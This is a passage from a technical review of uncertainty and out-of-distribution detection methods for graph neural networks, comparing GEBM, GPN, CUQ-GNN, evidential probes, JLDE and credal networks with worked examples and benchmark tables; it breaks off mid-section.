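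On left-out topics, the same averaging raises the AUROC from 81.8% to 92.8%. The trade-off also appears when the unfamiliar papers stay in the graph during training. The independent energy then scored 99.7% on Gaussian noise and 79.2% on left-out topics, while the group energy scored 62.8% on noise and 91.7% on left-out topics. No single amount of averaging is best for both tests, which is the reason for combining several energies.

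GEBM is the only score above 75% in all four columns of the table, though it is not the best in any of them. Its average over all the tests on each dataset was 5.8 to 10.9 percentage points higher than plain energy's. It also detected papers with only some of their features replaced by noise, where plain energy again became overconfident.

The results are less uniform on other graphs and networks. On the product graph Photo, GEBM's AUROC on word noise was only 64.2%. The noise is milder there because the features are much denser. It raises the number of features a product normally has from about 259 of 745 to about 372, whereas on CoraML it raises the count from about 50 to 1,440.

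GEBM's performance also depends on the type of network. With GATs it scored 76.5% on Gaussian noise, against 44.1% for plain energy, but it was worse on left-out topics (85.0% against 90.2%). With two other common types, GIN and GraphSAGE, it scored 53.6% and 54.7% on Gaussian noise. Fuchsgruber and colleagues describe the method as effective on all architectures, which seems too generous because, with two of the four, it is close to guessing on the test where the correction is most needed.

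GEBM did clearly worse than plain energy in one test, where the unfamiliar papers were those least central to the citation graph. On CoraML, it scored 57.7% and plain energy scored 74.2%. Fuchsgruber and colleagues object that epistemic uncertainty isn't necessarily high for a paper with few links. They add that many competing methods do well on this test only because their averaging rule favours nodes with many links, regardless of the score's quality. The objection is reasonable, since GCN averaging does give such nodes larger values.

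GEBM is also restricted to homophilic graphs, because disagreement between neighbours in heterophilic graphs would give familiar nodes high energy. *Uncertainty Estimation for Heterophilic Graphs Through the Lens of Information Theory* (2025) addresses the heterophilic case.

### Feature collapse and distance-preserving networks

The Gaussian correction can only help if unfamiliar nodes have unusual embeddings. Under feature collapse, the network maps unfamiliar nodes to the same region as familiar ones, as with the dogs and cats in Li and colleagues' image classifier. Every score computed from the embedding then fails, even if it handles distant points well. The information is lost when the network learns which features to keep, not through averaging or in the last layer.

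One remedy is to build the network so that different inputs must stay apart. Its layers are residual blocks of the form $h(x) = x + g(x)$. If $g$ can stretch the distance between two inputs by at most a factor $c < 1$, then

$$(1-c)\,\|x - x'\| \le \|h(x) - h(x')\| \le (1+c)\,\|x - x'\|$$

The lower bound prevents collapse because $g$ can cancel at most a fraction $c$ of the original difference, and the upper bound keeps small input changes from causing large changes in the embedding.

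Spectral normalisation enforces the limit on $g$ by estimating the largest singular value of each weight matrix during training and rescaling the matrix if that value is too high. *Multi-Label Out-of-Distribution Detection with Spectral Normalized Joint Energy* (2024) combines this technique with an energy score. However, the guarantee weakens quickly with depth, and ten blocks with $c = 0.9$ could still shrink a distance by a factor of ten billion.

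*Understanding Human Activity with Uncertainty Measure for Novelty in Graph Convolutional Networks* (2024) applies spectral normalisation to the residual connections of a graph network. According to the paper, ordinary residual connections blur distances, which makes unfamiliar inputs harder to detect.

On a graph, though, the inequality doesn't guarantee that two nodes with different values stay apart, because $g$ also depends on their neighbours. Suppose a block takes a paper's value and adds half the average over the paper and its neighbours. A paper with value 2 and one neighbour at −2 has an average of 0, so it stays at 2. A paper with value 1 and one neighbour at 3 has an average of 2, so it also ends up at 2. The two papers now have the same embedding, although $c$ is only 0.5.

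The first layer of Fuchsgruber and colleagues' GCN reduces 2,879 word features to 64 numbers, so it discards at least 2,815 independent directions of the input. Constraining the weights cannot make such a layer preserve all distances between inputs.

In an appendix on feature collapse, Fuchsgruber and colleagues tested GCNs with spectral normalisation at three weight scales, where a smaller scale limits the weights more tightly. The table gives AUROC in percent.

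| Weight scale | Plain energy, left-out classes | GEBM, left-out classes | Plain energy, Gaussian noise | GEBM, Gaussian noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 60.3 | 14.1 | 17.9 | 99.6 |
| 1.0 | 75.4 | 29.9 | 3.6 | 99.6 |
| 2.0 | 84.1 | 89.4 | 2.6 | 99.6 |

GEBM detects Gaussian noise almost perfectly at every scale, but at the two tighter scales it usually assigns lower uncertainty to left-out classes than to the classes it trained on. This may be because tight limits squeeze the training classes together, and nodes from other classes, which activate the learned features only weakly, end up in the dense region between them. Spectral normalisation without residual connections would also provide only the upper bound, which does not prevent collapse.

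Plain energy stays reversed on Gaussian noise throughout, with the noise scoring as more in-distribution than the real data, as the affine argument predicts. Spectral normalisation limits how fast the logits can grow with distance, but they still grow. Even a network that preserved distances perfectly would have this problem, because it would give a distant input a distant embedding, which the last layer would turn into a large logit.

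## Estimating evidence before or after message passing

GEBM scores each paper without its links, then averages the scores over the graph. Graph Posterior Network (GPN; Stadler et al., 2021) uses the same order, but it outputs evidence and trains its density model together with its encoder. *CUQ-GNN* (Damke and Hüllermeier, 2024) reverses the order by running message passing first and estimating density on the mixed embeddings. In a 2026 comparison, GPN was far worse than CUQ-GNN at detecting one kind of unusual paper, although its order looks safer because averaging embeddings first can hide unusual papers.

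### From density to evidence

GPN's encoder is a small network that turns a paper's own features into an embedding $z_v$. For each class, a normalising flow then estimates how densely that class fills the region around $z_v$. (A normalising flow bends a simple bell-shaped distribution into a more flexible one through a chain of invertible functions, which keeps the density easy to compute.) GPN converts the densities into evidence, spreads the evidence over the graph and adds one to get the Dirichlet parameters:

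$$e_{v,k} = N\, p(z_v \mid k)\, P(k), \qquad \tilde e_{v,k} = \sum_u \Pi_{vu}\, e_{u,k}, \qquad \alpha_{v,k} = 1 + \tilde e_{v,k}$$

$P(k)$ is the share of class $k$, and the certainty budget $N$ scales the evidence. The weights $\Pi_{vu}$ come from personalised PageRank and sum to one for each paper. On citation graphs, GPN typically averages for ten rounds, and each round combines 90% of the new average with 10% of the starting evidence.

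CUQ-GNN has no spreading step, because its embeddings already contain the neighbours' features:

$$z = \mathrm{GNN}(h(X), A)\, W, \qquad \alpha_{v,k} = 1 + N\, p(z_v \mid k)\, P(k)$$

Here $h$ is a small network applied to each paper separately, $A$ contains the links and $W$ is a weight matrix.

Suppose embeddings are single numbers, and the papers on two equally common topics follow bell curves centred at 2 and −2, each with a standard deviation of 1. With a budget of 100, an ordinary paper at 2 gets 100 × 0.399 × 0.5, or about 20 units of evidence, nearly all for the first topic. Its only neighbour has scrambled words that put it at 10, where both densities are practically zero, so the neighbour gets practically no evidence. GPN then spreads evidence between the two linked papers, weighting each paper's own evidence by 0.55 and the other's by 0.45. The scrambled paper ends up with 0.45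 × 20 = 9 units and Dirichlet parameters of about (10, 1), so the first topic has a probability of 0.91. The ordinary paper drops from 20 units to 11.

Applying the same weights to the embeddings instead moves the scrambled paper from 10 to 6.4 and the normal one from 2 to 5.6. Both new positions are far from either topic, so both papers get almost no evidence. The table lists each paper's total evidence for these and other starting positions.

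| Papers | Embeddings | Density first | Mixing first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two normal papers | 2 and 2 | 20.0 and 20.0 | 20.0 and 20.0 |
| Strongly scrambled, normal | 10 and 2 | 9.0 and 11.0 | 0.00 and 0.03 |
| Mildly scrambled, normal | 4 and 2 | 10.5 and 12.2 | 10.9 and 13.3 |
| Two unusual papers | 9 and −5 | 0.1 and 0.1 | 15.6 and 15.7 |

In the last row, the two papers' embeddings deviate in opposite directions, so averaging them cancels the deviations. Averaging the papers' evidence can't do this, because evidence is never negative. But this lower bound of zero is a disadvantage for GPN in the second row, because a very strange paper has no less evidence than a moderately strange one, and a single normal neighbour is enough to restore it.

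Stadler and colleagues designed GPN to satisfy three axioms. The refilling follows from the axiom that a paper with plenty of evidence should lower its neighbours' uncertainty. Another axiom is that unusual features should raise a paper's uncertainty in the absence of links. They prove that an isolated paper's evidence goes to zero as its features grow without limit. The proof assumes that each linear piece of the encoder has a weight matrix with independent rows, which need not hold for a ReLU encoder. For example, a single ReLU unit maps every negative input to zero, so the evidence would be the same at −1 and at −1,000,000.

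### The PubMed retest

In October 2026, Meneghini and colleagues retested nine evidential models, including GPN and three versions of CUQ-GNN, on PubMed, whose papers fall into three topics. In the leave-out-class test, they kept the papers on the missing topic in the graph without labels. For the noise tests, they altered 100 papers one at a time, so each had normal neighbours, and compared them with the unaltered test set. The table gives the AUROC of epistemic uncertainty and, in the last column, each model's accuracy on the papers with Gaussian noise, all in percent. CUQ-GCN, CUQ-GAT and CUQ-APPNP differ in how they pass messages. APPNP uses the same kind of ten-round averaging as GPN.

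| Model | Left-out topic | Word noise | Gaussian noise | Accuracy under Gaussian noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPN | 76.9 | 63.8 | 64.2 | 82 |
| CUQ-GCN | 59.1 | 55.4 | 94.5 | 34 |
| CUQ-GAT | 61.8 | 54.0 | 68.4 | 67 |
| CUQ-APPNP | 64.3 | 61.6 | 99.4 | 30 |

GPN trails CUQ-GCN by 30 points on Gaussian noise, where estimating density before mixing should help most because a paper's own features are extreme and its neighbours are normal. GPN's density estimate detects the noise, but spreading the evidence then averages most of that signal away. On CoraML, Stadler and colleagues found that GPN's evidence detected Gaussian noise with an AUROC of 100% before spreading and 56.5% after, and word noise with 89.5% before and 55.2% after. The AUROC for left-out topics rose from 81.0% to 86.3%. In CUQ-GNN, Gaussian noise is extreme enough to dominate the average, as in the second row of the two-paper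 table. Word noise is milder, and GPN keeps a small lead on it.

A high AUROC is not clearly the better outcome here. GPN was nearly as accurate on the noisy papers as on clean ones (84%), so high certainty was justified. CUQ-GCN's accuracy fell to about the level of guessing among three topics, so its high uncertainty was appropriate. The noise test also doesn't measure the effect on neighbours, because it takes its familiar papers from an unaltered graph. It would therefore miss the error in the two-paper example, where mixing first leaves the normal paper with almost no evidence.

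Part of CUQ-GCN's deficit on the left-out topic comes from which uncertainty score is used. Its aleatoric uncertainty reached 71.7%, close to GPN's 73.0%, so its output contained information about the unfamiliar papers that its epistemic score did not capture.

GPN and CUQ-GCN differ in more than the order of the steps. CUQ-GCN mixes through two layers with learned weights and a ReLU between them, whereas GPN averages for ten rounds without weights. CUQ-APPNP is a closer match to GPN, and on CoraML both have 186,620 parameters. The same trade-off appears between these two. On the other seven graphs that Meneghini and colleagues tested, CUQ-APPNP was always better on Gaussian noise, while GPN was better on left-out topics on six and level on Citeseer. The order of the steps is therefore the most likely cause of the trade-off, although the two encoders also learn different embeddings, because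 training adjusts GPN's encoder through averaged evidence and CUQ-APPNP's through averaged features.

Settings may also matter. Damke and Hüllermeier took most of CUQ-GNN's settings from GPN. CUQ-GCN and CUQ-GAT reached only 5% to 7% accuracy when retested on ogbn-arxiv with their recommended settings, although both had exceeded 73% on familiar classes in the original experiments.

The original PubMed results show the same pattern as the retest. GPN scored higher than CUQ-GCN on the left-out topic (73.0% against 59.6%) and lower on Gaussian noise (70.5% against 83.1%). But Damke and Hüllermeier report an accuracy of 30% for GPN in the noise test, compared with 82% in the retest, so the two set-ups can't have been equivalent.

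### When neighbours disagree

GPN's remaining axiom is that ambiguous or conflicting neighbours should raise a paper's aleatoric uncertainty. If two linked papers have evidence of (20, 0) and (0, 20), and spreading weights them equally, both end up with (10, 10). The entropy decomposition then gives each an aleatoric uncertainty of 0.67 and an epistemic uncertainty of only 0.02.

Damke and Hüllermeier object that more data could often resolve such a conflict. A paper gains citations as the dataset grows, whereas an atom in a molecule doesn't gain neighbours. In a standard model of network growth, a paper's links double when the graph quadruples in size. If most new neighbours share the paper's topic, they eventually outweigh the one that conflicts. But that condition may not hold for a paper that draws equally on two topics.

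*Linear Opinion Pooling for Uncertainty Quantification on Graphs* (2024) introduces a variant, LOP-GPN, that counts disagreement between neighbours as epistemic uncertainty. It takes a weighted mixture of the neighbours' Dirichlet distributions instead of averaging their evidence. In the example, the mixture is half Dirichlet (21, 1) and half Dirichlet (1, 21). The average prediction is still (0.5, 0.5), but the aleatoric uncertainty is now 0.17 and the epistemic uncertainty 0.53.

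In the PubMed retest, LOP-GPN's epistemic score beat GPN's on both kinds of noise (68.9% on word noise and 76.7% on Gaussian noise) but did worse on the left-out topic, at 65.1%. On a graph of computer science co-authors, the epistemic score's AUROC for left-out classes was 14.9%, so it usually ranked unfamiliar nodes as more certain. The aleatoric score reached 88.3% on the same graph. The pooling rule may be responsible for the poor epistemic result. With two topics, two linked papers without any evidence agree perfectly and have an epistemic uncertainty of 0.19, well below the 0.53 of two confident papers that disagree. *Linear Opinion Pooling for Uncertainty Quantification on Graphs* concludes that the best method probably lies between the two kinds of pooling, but that it is not clear how to build one.

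CUQ-GNN learns from the data how to combine neighbours instead of using a preset rule. Damke and Hüllermeier acknowledge that it therefore offers no guarantee about how its uncertainty behaves.

### Keeping linked papers close together

Feature collapse breaks GPN's density estimates, just as it breaks GEBM's Gaussian correction. *Improvements on Uncertainty Quantification for Node Classification via Distance-Based Regularization*, by Hart, Yu and colleagues, proves that the main term of GPN's loss does nothing to prevent this collapse. This term, the evidence cross-entropy that EFGNN also uses, is the expected $-\log p$ of the correct class under the predicted Dirichlet distribution. If the training classes don't overlap and the network is flexible enough, it can bring this term arbitrarily close to zero by squeezing each class into a tiny, very dense ball. The loss doesn't depend on the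 positions of any other papers.

Hart and colleagues add a penalty over linked papers, in one of two forms:

$$R_{\text{embedding}} = \sum_{(u,v)} \|z_u - z_v\|^2, \qquad R_{\text{evidence}} = \sum_{(u,v)} \big[\mathrm{KL}(D_u \| D_v) + \mathrm{KL}(D_v \| D_u)\big]$$

$D_v$ is paper $v$'s Dirichlet distribution before spreading, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Papers on a missing topic mostly cite each other, so the penalty should keep them together and stop the encoder from scattering them among the training classes. But neither form pushes different groups apart, and both would be zero if all papers had the same embedding.

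In the PubMed retest, the evidence form raised GPN's AUROC on the left-out topic from 76.9% to 85.7%, the highest epistemic score of any evidential model there. The embedding form scored 76.4%, no better than plain GPN. Hart and colleagues had reported a rise from 73.9% to 81.8% on PubMed, but in their ablation, 4.4 of those 7.9 points came from retuning another loss term. Retuning can't explain the gain in the retest, because both forms used the same retuned setting and only the evidence form improved.

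Neither form helped much with noise. The evidence form scored 61.5% on word noise and 62.1% on Gaussian noise, slightly below plain GPN. On the Computers product graph, the evidence form also lowered the AUROC for left-out classes from 76.2% to 51.1% and accuracy from 81.0% to 38.1%.

### A probe on frozen embeddings

All of these methods train a whole network. Yu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Evidential Uncertainty Probes for Graph Neural Networks*, instead left a trained graph network unchanged and attached a small two-layer network, the Evidential Probing Network (EPN), to its embeddings. The probe outputs a single number, the total evidence $e$. With $C$ classes and the frozen network's probabilities $p_k$, the Dirichlet parameters are

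$$\alpha_k = (C + e)\, p_k$$

so the probe changes how much evidence supports a prediction but not the prediction itself.

The basic loss is the same expected $-\log p$ as in GPN. For a paper with correct class $y$, it equals $\psi(C+e) - \psi((C+e)\,p_y)$, where $\psi$ is the digamma function. With two topics and a probability of 0.9 on the correct one, the loss is 0.138 with no evidence and 0.106 with 100 units. If the network is wrong and gives the correct topic only 0.1, the loss still falls, from 5.71 to 2.35. With the probabilities frozen, more evidence lowers the loss for every labelled paper, right or wrong, and the training set has no unfamiliar papers to counteract this. Yu and colleagues prove that a probe can approach the lowest possible loss by ignoring the embedding and outputting an ever larger constant, which gives familiar and unfamiliar papers the same evidence.

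They add two regularisers. Intra-class evidence-based (ICE) regularisation gives the probe's last hidden layer one entry $q_k$ per class and penalises $\sum_k (\alpha_k - q_k)^2$. The hidden layer then has to follow the class probabilities, so the probe's output has to depend on the embedding. The penalty alone doesn't make the total evidence vary, since a hidden layer equal to the probabilities times a constant would satisfy it with the same total everywhere.

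Yu and colleagues prove that ICE separates familiar from unfamiliar papers in an idealised case where two classes lie far apart, unfamiliar papers lie midway between them, and the probe has a restricted form in which evidence is lowest in the middle. With this form, evidence also keeps growing beyond each class, so an unfamiliar paper beyond either class would look more familiar than the training papers, as it did with plain energy.

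Positive-confidence learning (PCL) uses the frozen network's confidence $r$ as a stand-in for the chance that a paper is familiar:

$$\max(0,\, 100 - e)^2 + \frac{1-r}{r}\,\max(0,\, e)^2$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives $e = 100r$, so PCL pulls the evidence for a paper with a confidence of 0.9 towards 90 units and for one with a confidence of 0.5 towards 50. By itself, PCL would therefore train the probe to reproduce the confidence score, which is available without a probe.

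Yu and colleagues compared 14 methods on eight graphs, with five choices of left-out classes on each. The probe with both regularisers had the best average rank for detecting these classes, 3.8, compared with 6.0 for both GPN and GNNSafe, 9.2 for the basic probe and 9.7 for plain confidence. On ogbn-arxiv, for one choice of left-out classes, ICE raised the probe's AUROC by 9.6 points and PCL added another 7.3, bringing it to 84.0%. On PubMed, the regularised probe's AUROC was only 68.4%, and its average rank was 8.8, the same as the basic probe's.

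The ranks slightly favour the probe because Yu and colleagues tuned the regularisers' weights on one of the detection settings. They also found that spreading uncertainty over links, without a probe, improved an ordinary evidential graph network's average rank from 9.5 to 4.9.

The main practical benefit is speed. On ogbn-arxiv, the regularised probe trained in about a fifteenth of the time needed for a GCN and less than a seventieth of the time needed for GPN, although it requires an already trained network.

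The choice of that network considerably affected the probe's AUROC on Photo, which was 86.5% with a GCN's embeddings and 93.5% with a GAT's. Both are upper-layer embeddings, and training the probe cannot restore information they lack. In an example from Hart and colleagues, a network that only has to distinguish papers on support vector machines from papers on neural networks can discard words such as "actor-critic", which would identify papers on reinforcement learning. If a reinforcement-learning paper then has the same embedding as an ordinary neural-network paper, any function of the embedding gives both the same evidence.

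Spreading evidence over links may not help either. Hart and colleagues construct a graph in which unfamiliar papers overlap with one training class and link only to that class and each other. GPN can then give the unfamiliar papers unlimited evidence while classifying every familiar paper correctly. A probe on frozen embeddings cannot prevent this overlap, but a penalty that changes the encoder during training could in principle.

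### What determines the amount of evidence

Even if the embedding keeps everything relevant, the evidence may not measure how much the network has learned. Meneghini and colleagues prove this for a family of evidential graph models by working out what their training losses reward with unlimited data. GPN's full loss for one paper is

$$\mathbb{E}_{p \sim \mathrm{Dir}(\alpha)}[-\log p_y] - \lambda H(\mathrm{Dir}(\alpha))$$

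where the entropy term $H$ rewards spread-out distributions, and $\lambda$ is a fixed setting. If the paper's true class probabilities are $\eta_k$, the best possible parameters are

$$\alpha_k = 1 + \frac{\eta_k}{\lambda}, \qquad \alpha_0 = C + \frac{1}{\lambda}$$

With PubMed's three topics and the usual $\lambda$ of 0.001, the optimal $\alpha_0$ is 1,003 for every familiar paper, regardless of the number of training labels. Lowering $\lambda$ to 0.00001 raises it to 100,003 with no new labels. Epistemic uncertainty should shrink towards zero as data accumulate, but at this optimum it stays at a positive value set by $\lambda$. The same holds for CUQ-GNN, and LOP-GPN keeps some epistemic uncertainty even if all neighbours agree. In Meneghini and colleagues' experiments, the epistemic uncertainty of these models stayed roughly constant as the synthetic graphs grew.

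The proof assumes a fixed prior (the 1 in each parameter), a $\lambda$ that stays above zero, and a network flexible enough to reach the optimum exactly. Trained networks can be far from that optimum. An $\alpha_0$ of 1,003 would give GPN an epistemic uncertainty of about 0.001 on PubMed, but the average in the retest was 0.000005. The result also applies only to papers from the distribution that produced the training data. A density model can still give a scrambled paper very little evidence, so the result is compatible with good detection results.

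S-BGCN-K, another evidential model, is a partial exception because its prior isn't fixed. It adds evidence for each labelled node nearby in the graph, so its evidence can grow without limit as labels accumulate. But the probabilities it converges to depend on how the prior weights distance, and may differ from the true ones. The random dropout it uses for prediction can also keep its uncertainty above zero.

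For the other models, $\lambda$ could shrink as the training set grows. Setting it to $1/n$ for $n$ labelled papers would make the optimal $\alpha_0$ equal to $C + n$. But every familiar paper would still have the same $\alpha_0$, including one from a subfield with only two labelled examples.

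## Estimating density from every layer instead of the last

GPN estimates density before message passing and CUQ-GNN estimates it afterwards, and each misses some unusual nodes that the other detects. Another option is to estimate density on the embeddings from all layers together. *Uncertainty Estimation for Heterophilic Graphs Through the Lens of Information Theory* proposed this in 2025 for heterophilic graphs, on which GEBM and GNNSafe tend to do badly. Later that year, Tolloso and Bacciu tested a similar score on six graphs, and it did worse than guessing on four of them.

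### Information about a label, layer by layer

The case for using every layer rests on mutual information, which measures how much one variable reveals about another:

$$I(X;Y) = \sum_{x,y} p(x,y)\,\log_2 \frac{p(x,y)}{p(x)\,p(y)}$$

With base-2 logarithms, the unit is the bit. Suppose papers split evenly between two topics. A word that occurs in every paper on one topic and in none on the other gives one bit of information about the topic. A word that occurs in 90% of the papers on one topic and 10% of those on the other gives 0.53 bits, and a word equally common in both gives none.

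In a network without a graph, each layer computes its output from the previous layer's output alone. Information about the label $Y$ can then never increase from one layer's embedding $Z^{(i)}$ to the next:

$$I(Y;Z^{(i+1)}) \le I(Y;Z^{(i)})$$

The data processing inequality implies that once a layer has given two inputs the same embedding, no later layer can separate them. A density score computed at the last layer therefore depends on the information that all earlier layers have preserved.

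The inequality doesn't hold for a single node's embedding in a graph network, because each layer also brings in the neighbours' embeddings. Suppose paper v has one link, to paper u. Each has a single feature, which is 0 or 1 with equal probability and independently of the other, and v's label is u's feature. Initially, v's embedding is its own feature, which gives no information about the label. After one layer that averages the two features, v's embedding is 0, 0.5 or 1. The values 0 and 1 determine the label, but 0.5, which occurs half the time, gives no information about it, so the embedding now contains half a bit of information about the label.

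We can recover the other half if we have both v's original feature and the average, because we can then work out u's feature by subtraction. The two embeddings together give one full bit, although alone the original feature gives nothing and the average gives only half a bit.

The inequality still holds for the embeddings of all nodes taken together, because each layer computes them from the previous layer's full set of embeddings. Message passing only moves information between nodes, so one node can gain information that was previously available only at another.

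### The data processing equality

*Uncertainty Estimation for Heterophilic Graphs Through the Lens of Information Theory* replaces the inequality with an exact account of how one node's information changes. Let $G^{(i)}$ be the features of the nodes exactly $i$ links away, and $G^{(0:i)}$ everything within $i$ links, including the node itself. Then

$$I(Y;Z^{(i+1)}) - I(Y;Z^{(i)}) = \Delta_+^{(i+1)} - \Delta_-^{(0:i)}$$

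The paper calls this the data processing equality and proves it for message passing in general, whatever functions the layers use.

**The loss term, $\Delta_-$,** concerns nodes that were already within reach:

$$\Delta_-^{(0:i)} = I(Y;G^{(0:i)} \mid Z^{(i+1)}) - I(Y;G^{(0:i)} \mid Z^{(i)})$$

A term such as $I(Y;G \mid Z)$ is the information that $G$ gives about the label beyond what $Z$ gives. The first term is therefore the label information from the nodes within reach that the new embedding lacks, and the second is what the old embedding lacked. $\Delta_-$ is positive if the new embedding lacks more, meaning the node has lost information, and negative if it lacks less, meaning the node has recovered information its neighbours had kept. The node can't recover more than the total information that the nodes within reach have about the label.

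**The gain term, $\Delta_+$,** comes from the next ring of neighbours:

$$\Delta_+^{(i+1)} = I(Y;G^{(i+1)} \mid G^{(0:i)}) - I(Y;G^{(i+1)} \mid G^{(0:i)}, Z^{(i+1)})$$

The first term is everything new this ring could add, and the second is the part the layer leaves out of the embedding. The difference is never negative.

All of these effects appear in the two-paper example if each layer instead replaces a paper's embedding with its neighbour's, so that v and u swap embeddings at every layer.

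| Layer | v's embedding | Information about v's label | $\Delta_-$ | $\Delta_+$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | v's feature | 0 bits | | |
| 1 | u's feature | 1 bit | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | v's feature | 0 bits | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | u's feature | 1 bit | −1 | 0 |

The first layer gains one bit from the neighbour, the second loses it, and the third recovers it. A density estimate using only the second layer would miss the one feature that determines the label.

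### How much the next ring can add

The possible gain depends on how much the new neighbours repeat what is already within reach. The paper defines an information-based homophily,

$$h^{(i+1)} = I(G^{(i+1)};G^{(0:i)}) - I(G^{(i+1)};G^{(0:i)} \mid Y)$$

which is the information that the next ring shares with the nodes within reach, minus the part of it that has nothing to do with the label. The gain then satisfies

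$$\Delta_+^{(i+1)} \le I(Y;G^{(i+1)}) - h^{(i+1)}$$

Suppose linked papers always share a topic, and a certain word occurs in 90% of the papers on one topic and 10% of the papers on the other. A paper's own use of the word gives 0.53 bits about its topic. Its neighbour's use of the word also gives 0.53 bits, but 0.32 of those are redundant with the paper's own use, so the neighbour adds at most 0.21. In the example where v's label was u's feature, the two features shared no information, so $h$ is zero and the neighbour can add a full bit.

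The paper concludes that one layer is enough for density estimation on homophilic graphs, whereas on heterophilic graphs each layer tends to have different information. The proof doesn't fully support the claim about heterophilic graphs, because $h$ doesn't measure whether linked nodes share a class. If every paper in the example linked only to papers on the other topic, the graph would be as heterophilic as possible, but a neighbour's word would be just as predictable as before, and all the numbers would stay the same, including the maximum gain of 0.21 bits. Whether one layer is enough depends on whether neighbours are redundant, which they can be even in a heterophilic graph. The paper acknowledges that $h$ typically can't be computed on real data, so it is hard to check which kind of graph a benchmark is.

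The equality concerns information about the label, but a density score must also detect nodes that are unusual in ways irrelevant to the label. The theory is a good reason to try several layers, but experiments are needed to show whether they improve detection.

### Joint latent density estimation

The method the paper derives from this argument, joint latent density estimation (JLDE), is deliberately simple and works post hoc:

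1. Run the trained network and keep each node's embedding from every layer.
2. Compress each layer's embeddings with principal component analysis, which finds the directions of greatest variation, and keep enough directions to preserve 95% of the variance.
3. Join the compressed embeddings of each node into one long vector $\tilde z_v$.
4. Find the $k = 5$ training nodes whose joined vectors are closest, and use the distance to them as epistemic uncertainty:

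$$u(v) = \Big(\frac{1}{k}\sum_{t \in \mathrm{NN}_k(v)} \|\tilde z_v - \tilde z_t\|\Big)^2$$

A node far from all training nodes is in a low-density region and gets a high score. Unlike GEBM and GNNSafe, JLDE never averages scores over neighbours, so it doesn't assume that neighbours are alike.

Joining the layers can reveal unusual nodes that no single layer would. Suppose a network has two layers with one number each, and every training node has the values (1, 1) or (−1, −1). A node with values (1, −1) looks normal in each layer, because both numbers occur in training. The distances to the nearest training value in each layer therefore add up to 0. But no training node has this combination, and the nearest one is at distance 2 in the joined space.

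### Tests on heterophilic graphs

The most heterophilic test graph is Roman-Empire, built from the English Wikipedia article on the Roman Empire. *Random-Set Graph Neural Networks* (Woodley, Tolloso and colleagues, 2026) describes each node as a word in the text, with links between words that are next to each other or grammatically dependent. The classes are 18 syntactic roles, and only 5% of the links join words of the same class. In Amazon-Ratings, another of the graphs, the nodes are products that customers buy together and the classes are average ratings. Chameleon and Squirrel contain linked Wikipedia pages, with classes based on monthly traffic.

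The table gives AUROC in percent for left-out classes. GPN is a separate network, and the other scores all come from the same GCN with residual connections.

| Dataset | Same-class links | Plain energy | GNNSafe | GEBM | GPN | JLDE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roman-Empire | 5% | 72.5 | 64.8 | 53.6 | 64.0 | 76.9 |
| Amazon-Ratings | 38% | 48.9 | 48.0 | 49.9 | 51.5 | 61.2 |
| Chameleon | 24% | 35.7 | 36.6 | 66.4 | 71.6 | 61.5 |
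| Squirrel | 21% | 29.3 | 38.9 | 61.5 | 73.5 | 54.7 |
| CoraML | 79% | 76.0 | 80.7 | 81.4 | 81.9 | 80.8 |
| PubMed | 80% | 58.0 | 60.8 | 65.0 | 68.2 | 59.4 |

On Roman-Empire, averaging scores over neighbours clearly hurts detection. GNNSafe, which averages plain energy scores this way, does 7.7 points worse than plain energy alone, and GEBM is barely better than guessing. *Decoupled Graph Energy-based Model for Node Out-of-Distribution Detection on Heterophilic Graphs* (2025) also attributes GNNSafe's poor results on heterophilic graphs to its propagation. The paper's method, DeGEM, models the data distribution instead of taking energies from a classifier's logits. It improved average AUROC over earlier methods by 6.71% on homophilic graphs and 20.29% on heterophilic ones.

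JLDE scores best on Roman-Empire, but its margin for left-out classes is modest. The network's ordinary confidence reached 73.3% on this task, and an ensemble of ten networks reached 76.2%. The margin is larger for near noise, which on this dataset replaces a word's features with random numbers of the same mean and variance. JLDE detected near noise with an AUROC of 93.8%, compared with 81.3% for plain energy and 66.4% for GEBM.

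Heterophily alone doesn't explain that result. On the four graphs where near noise imitates word features, JLDE scored between 43.1% and 64.3%, with the lowest score on heterophilic Squirrel. The kind of feature may matter more here than the kind of graph. Far noise was easy to detect on every graph, with an AUROC of at least 95.7%.

The results on Chameleon and Squirrel fit the paper's argument poorly. Both datasets are heterophilic, but GEBM and GPN, which assume homophily, detected left-out classes better than JLDE did. The exact order is uncertain because the results varied a lot between runs, with standard deviations of 4 to 9 points for JLDE and GEBM. The paper concentrates on Roman-Empire and Amazon-Ratings, which it considers better benchmarks, and its only comment on Chameleon and Squirrel is that JLDE is the most consistent post-hoc method there.

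A test on synthetic graphs is cleaner because it varies only the linking pattern. The graphs had two familiar classes and one unfamiliar class. As links within classes became rarer, GEBM's AUROC fell while JLDE's held steady.

On homophilic graphs, JLDE performs about as well as other post-hoc scores. On CoraML it nearly matches GEBM (80.8% against 81.4%), although GEBM averages over neighbours and JLDE doesn't. On PubMed it scores 5.6 points lower than GEBM.

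### Which layers matter

The JLDE paper's ablation compared density estimates from each layer separately, the first and last layers joined, all layers joined, and all layers with their separate scores averaged. On Roman-Empire and Amazon-Ratings, joining all layers detected left-out classes best. Its advantage over averaging suggests that unusual combinations across layers matter, as in the (1, −1) example. On CoraML, the last layer alone did as well as all layers together. The other three kinds of network tested showed similar patterns.

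Three of the four kinds of network already had residual connections, and the fourth, GPRGNN, adds up averages over different distances with learned weights. Residual connections matter a great deal on heterophilic graphs such as Roman-Empire, where they raised a GCN's accuracy from 62.7% to 80.7%. The last embedding of a network with these connections is the sum of the input embedding and every layer's change to it, so it already contains some information from early layers. JLDE improves on this by keeping the layers separate. If one node's embedding goes from 3 to 2 and another's goes from 1 to 2, their last embeddings are identical, but their joined vectors, (3, 2) and (1, 2), differ.

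The results therefore show what joint density adds to networks designed to preserve early information. They are weaker evidence about plain GCNs, where the last embedding has lost more of that information and the earlier layers might be either more useful or harder to combine with the last one.

The choice of density estimator also matters. With another of the residual networks, a nearest-neighbour score reached 81.5% on left-out classes in Roman-Empire, while a mixture of Gaussians reached 74.6%. On Squirrel the mixture did better, with 68.7% compared with 62.5% for nearest neighbours.

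### Credal graph networks

Tolloso and Bacciu also use embeddings from all layers, but they train a network to turn them into a credal set, which is a set of probability distributions that are all considered plausible. An ordinary network might give a probability of 0.73 that a paper belongs to a particular topic, while a credal network gives a range, such as 0.50 to 0.88.

For each class $k$, the network outputs a midpoint and a half-width, which define an interval $[a_k^L, a_k^U]$ of possible logits. An interval version of softmax turns these into lower and upper probabilities:

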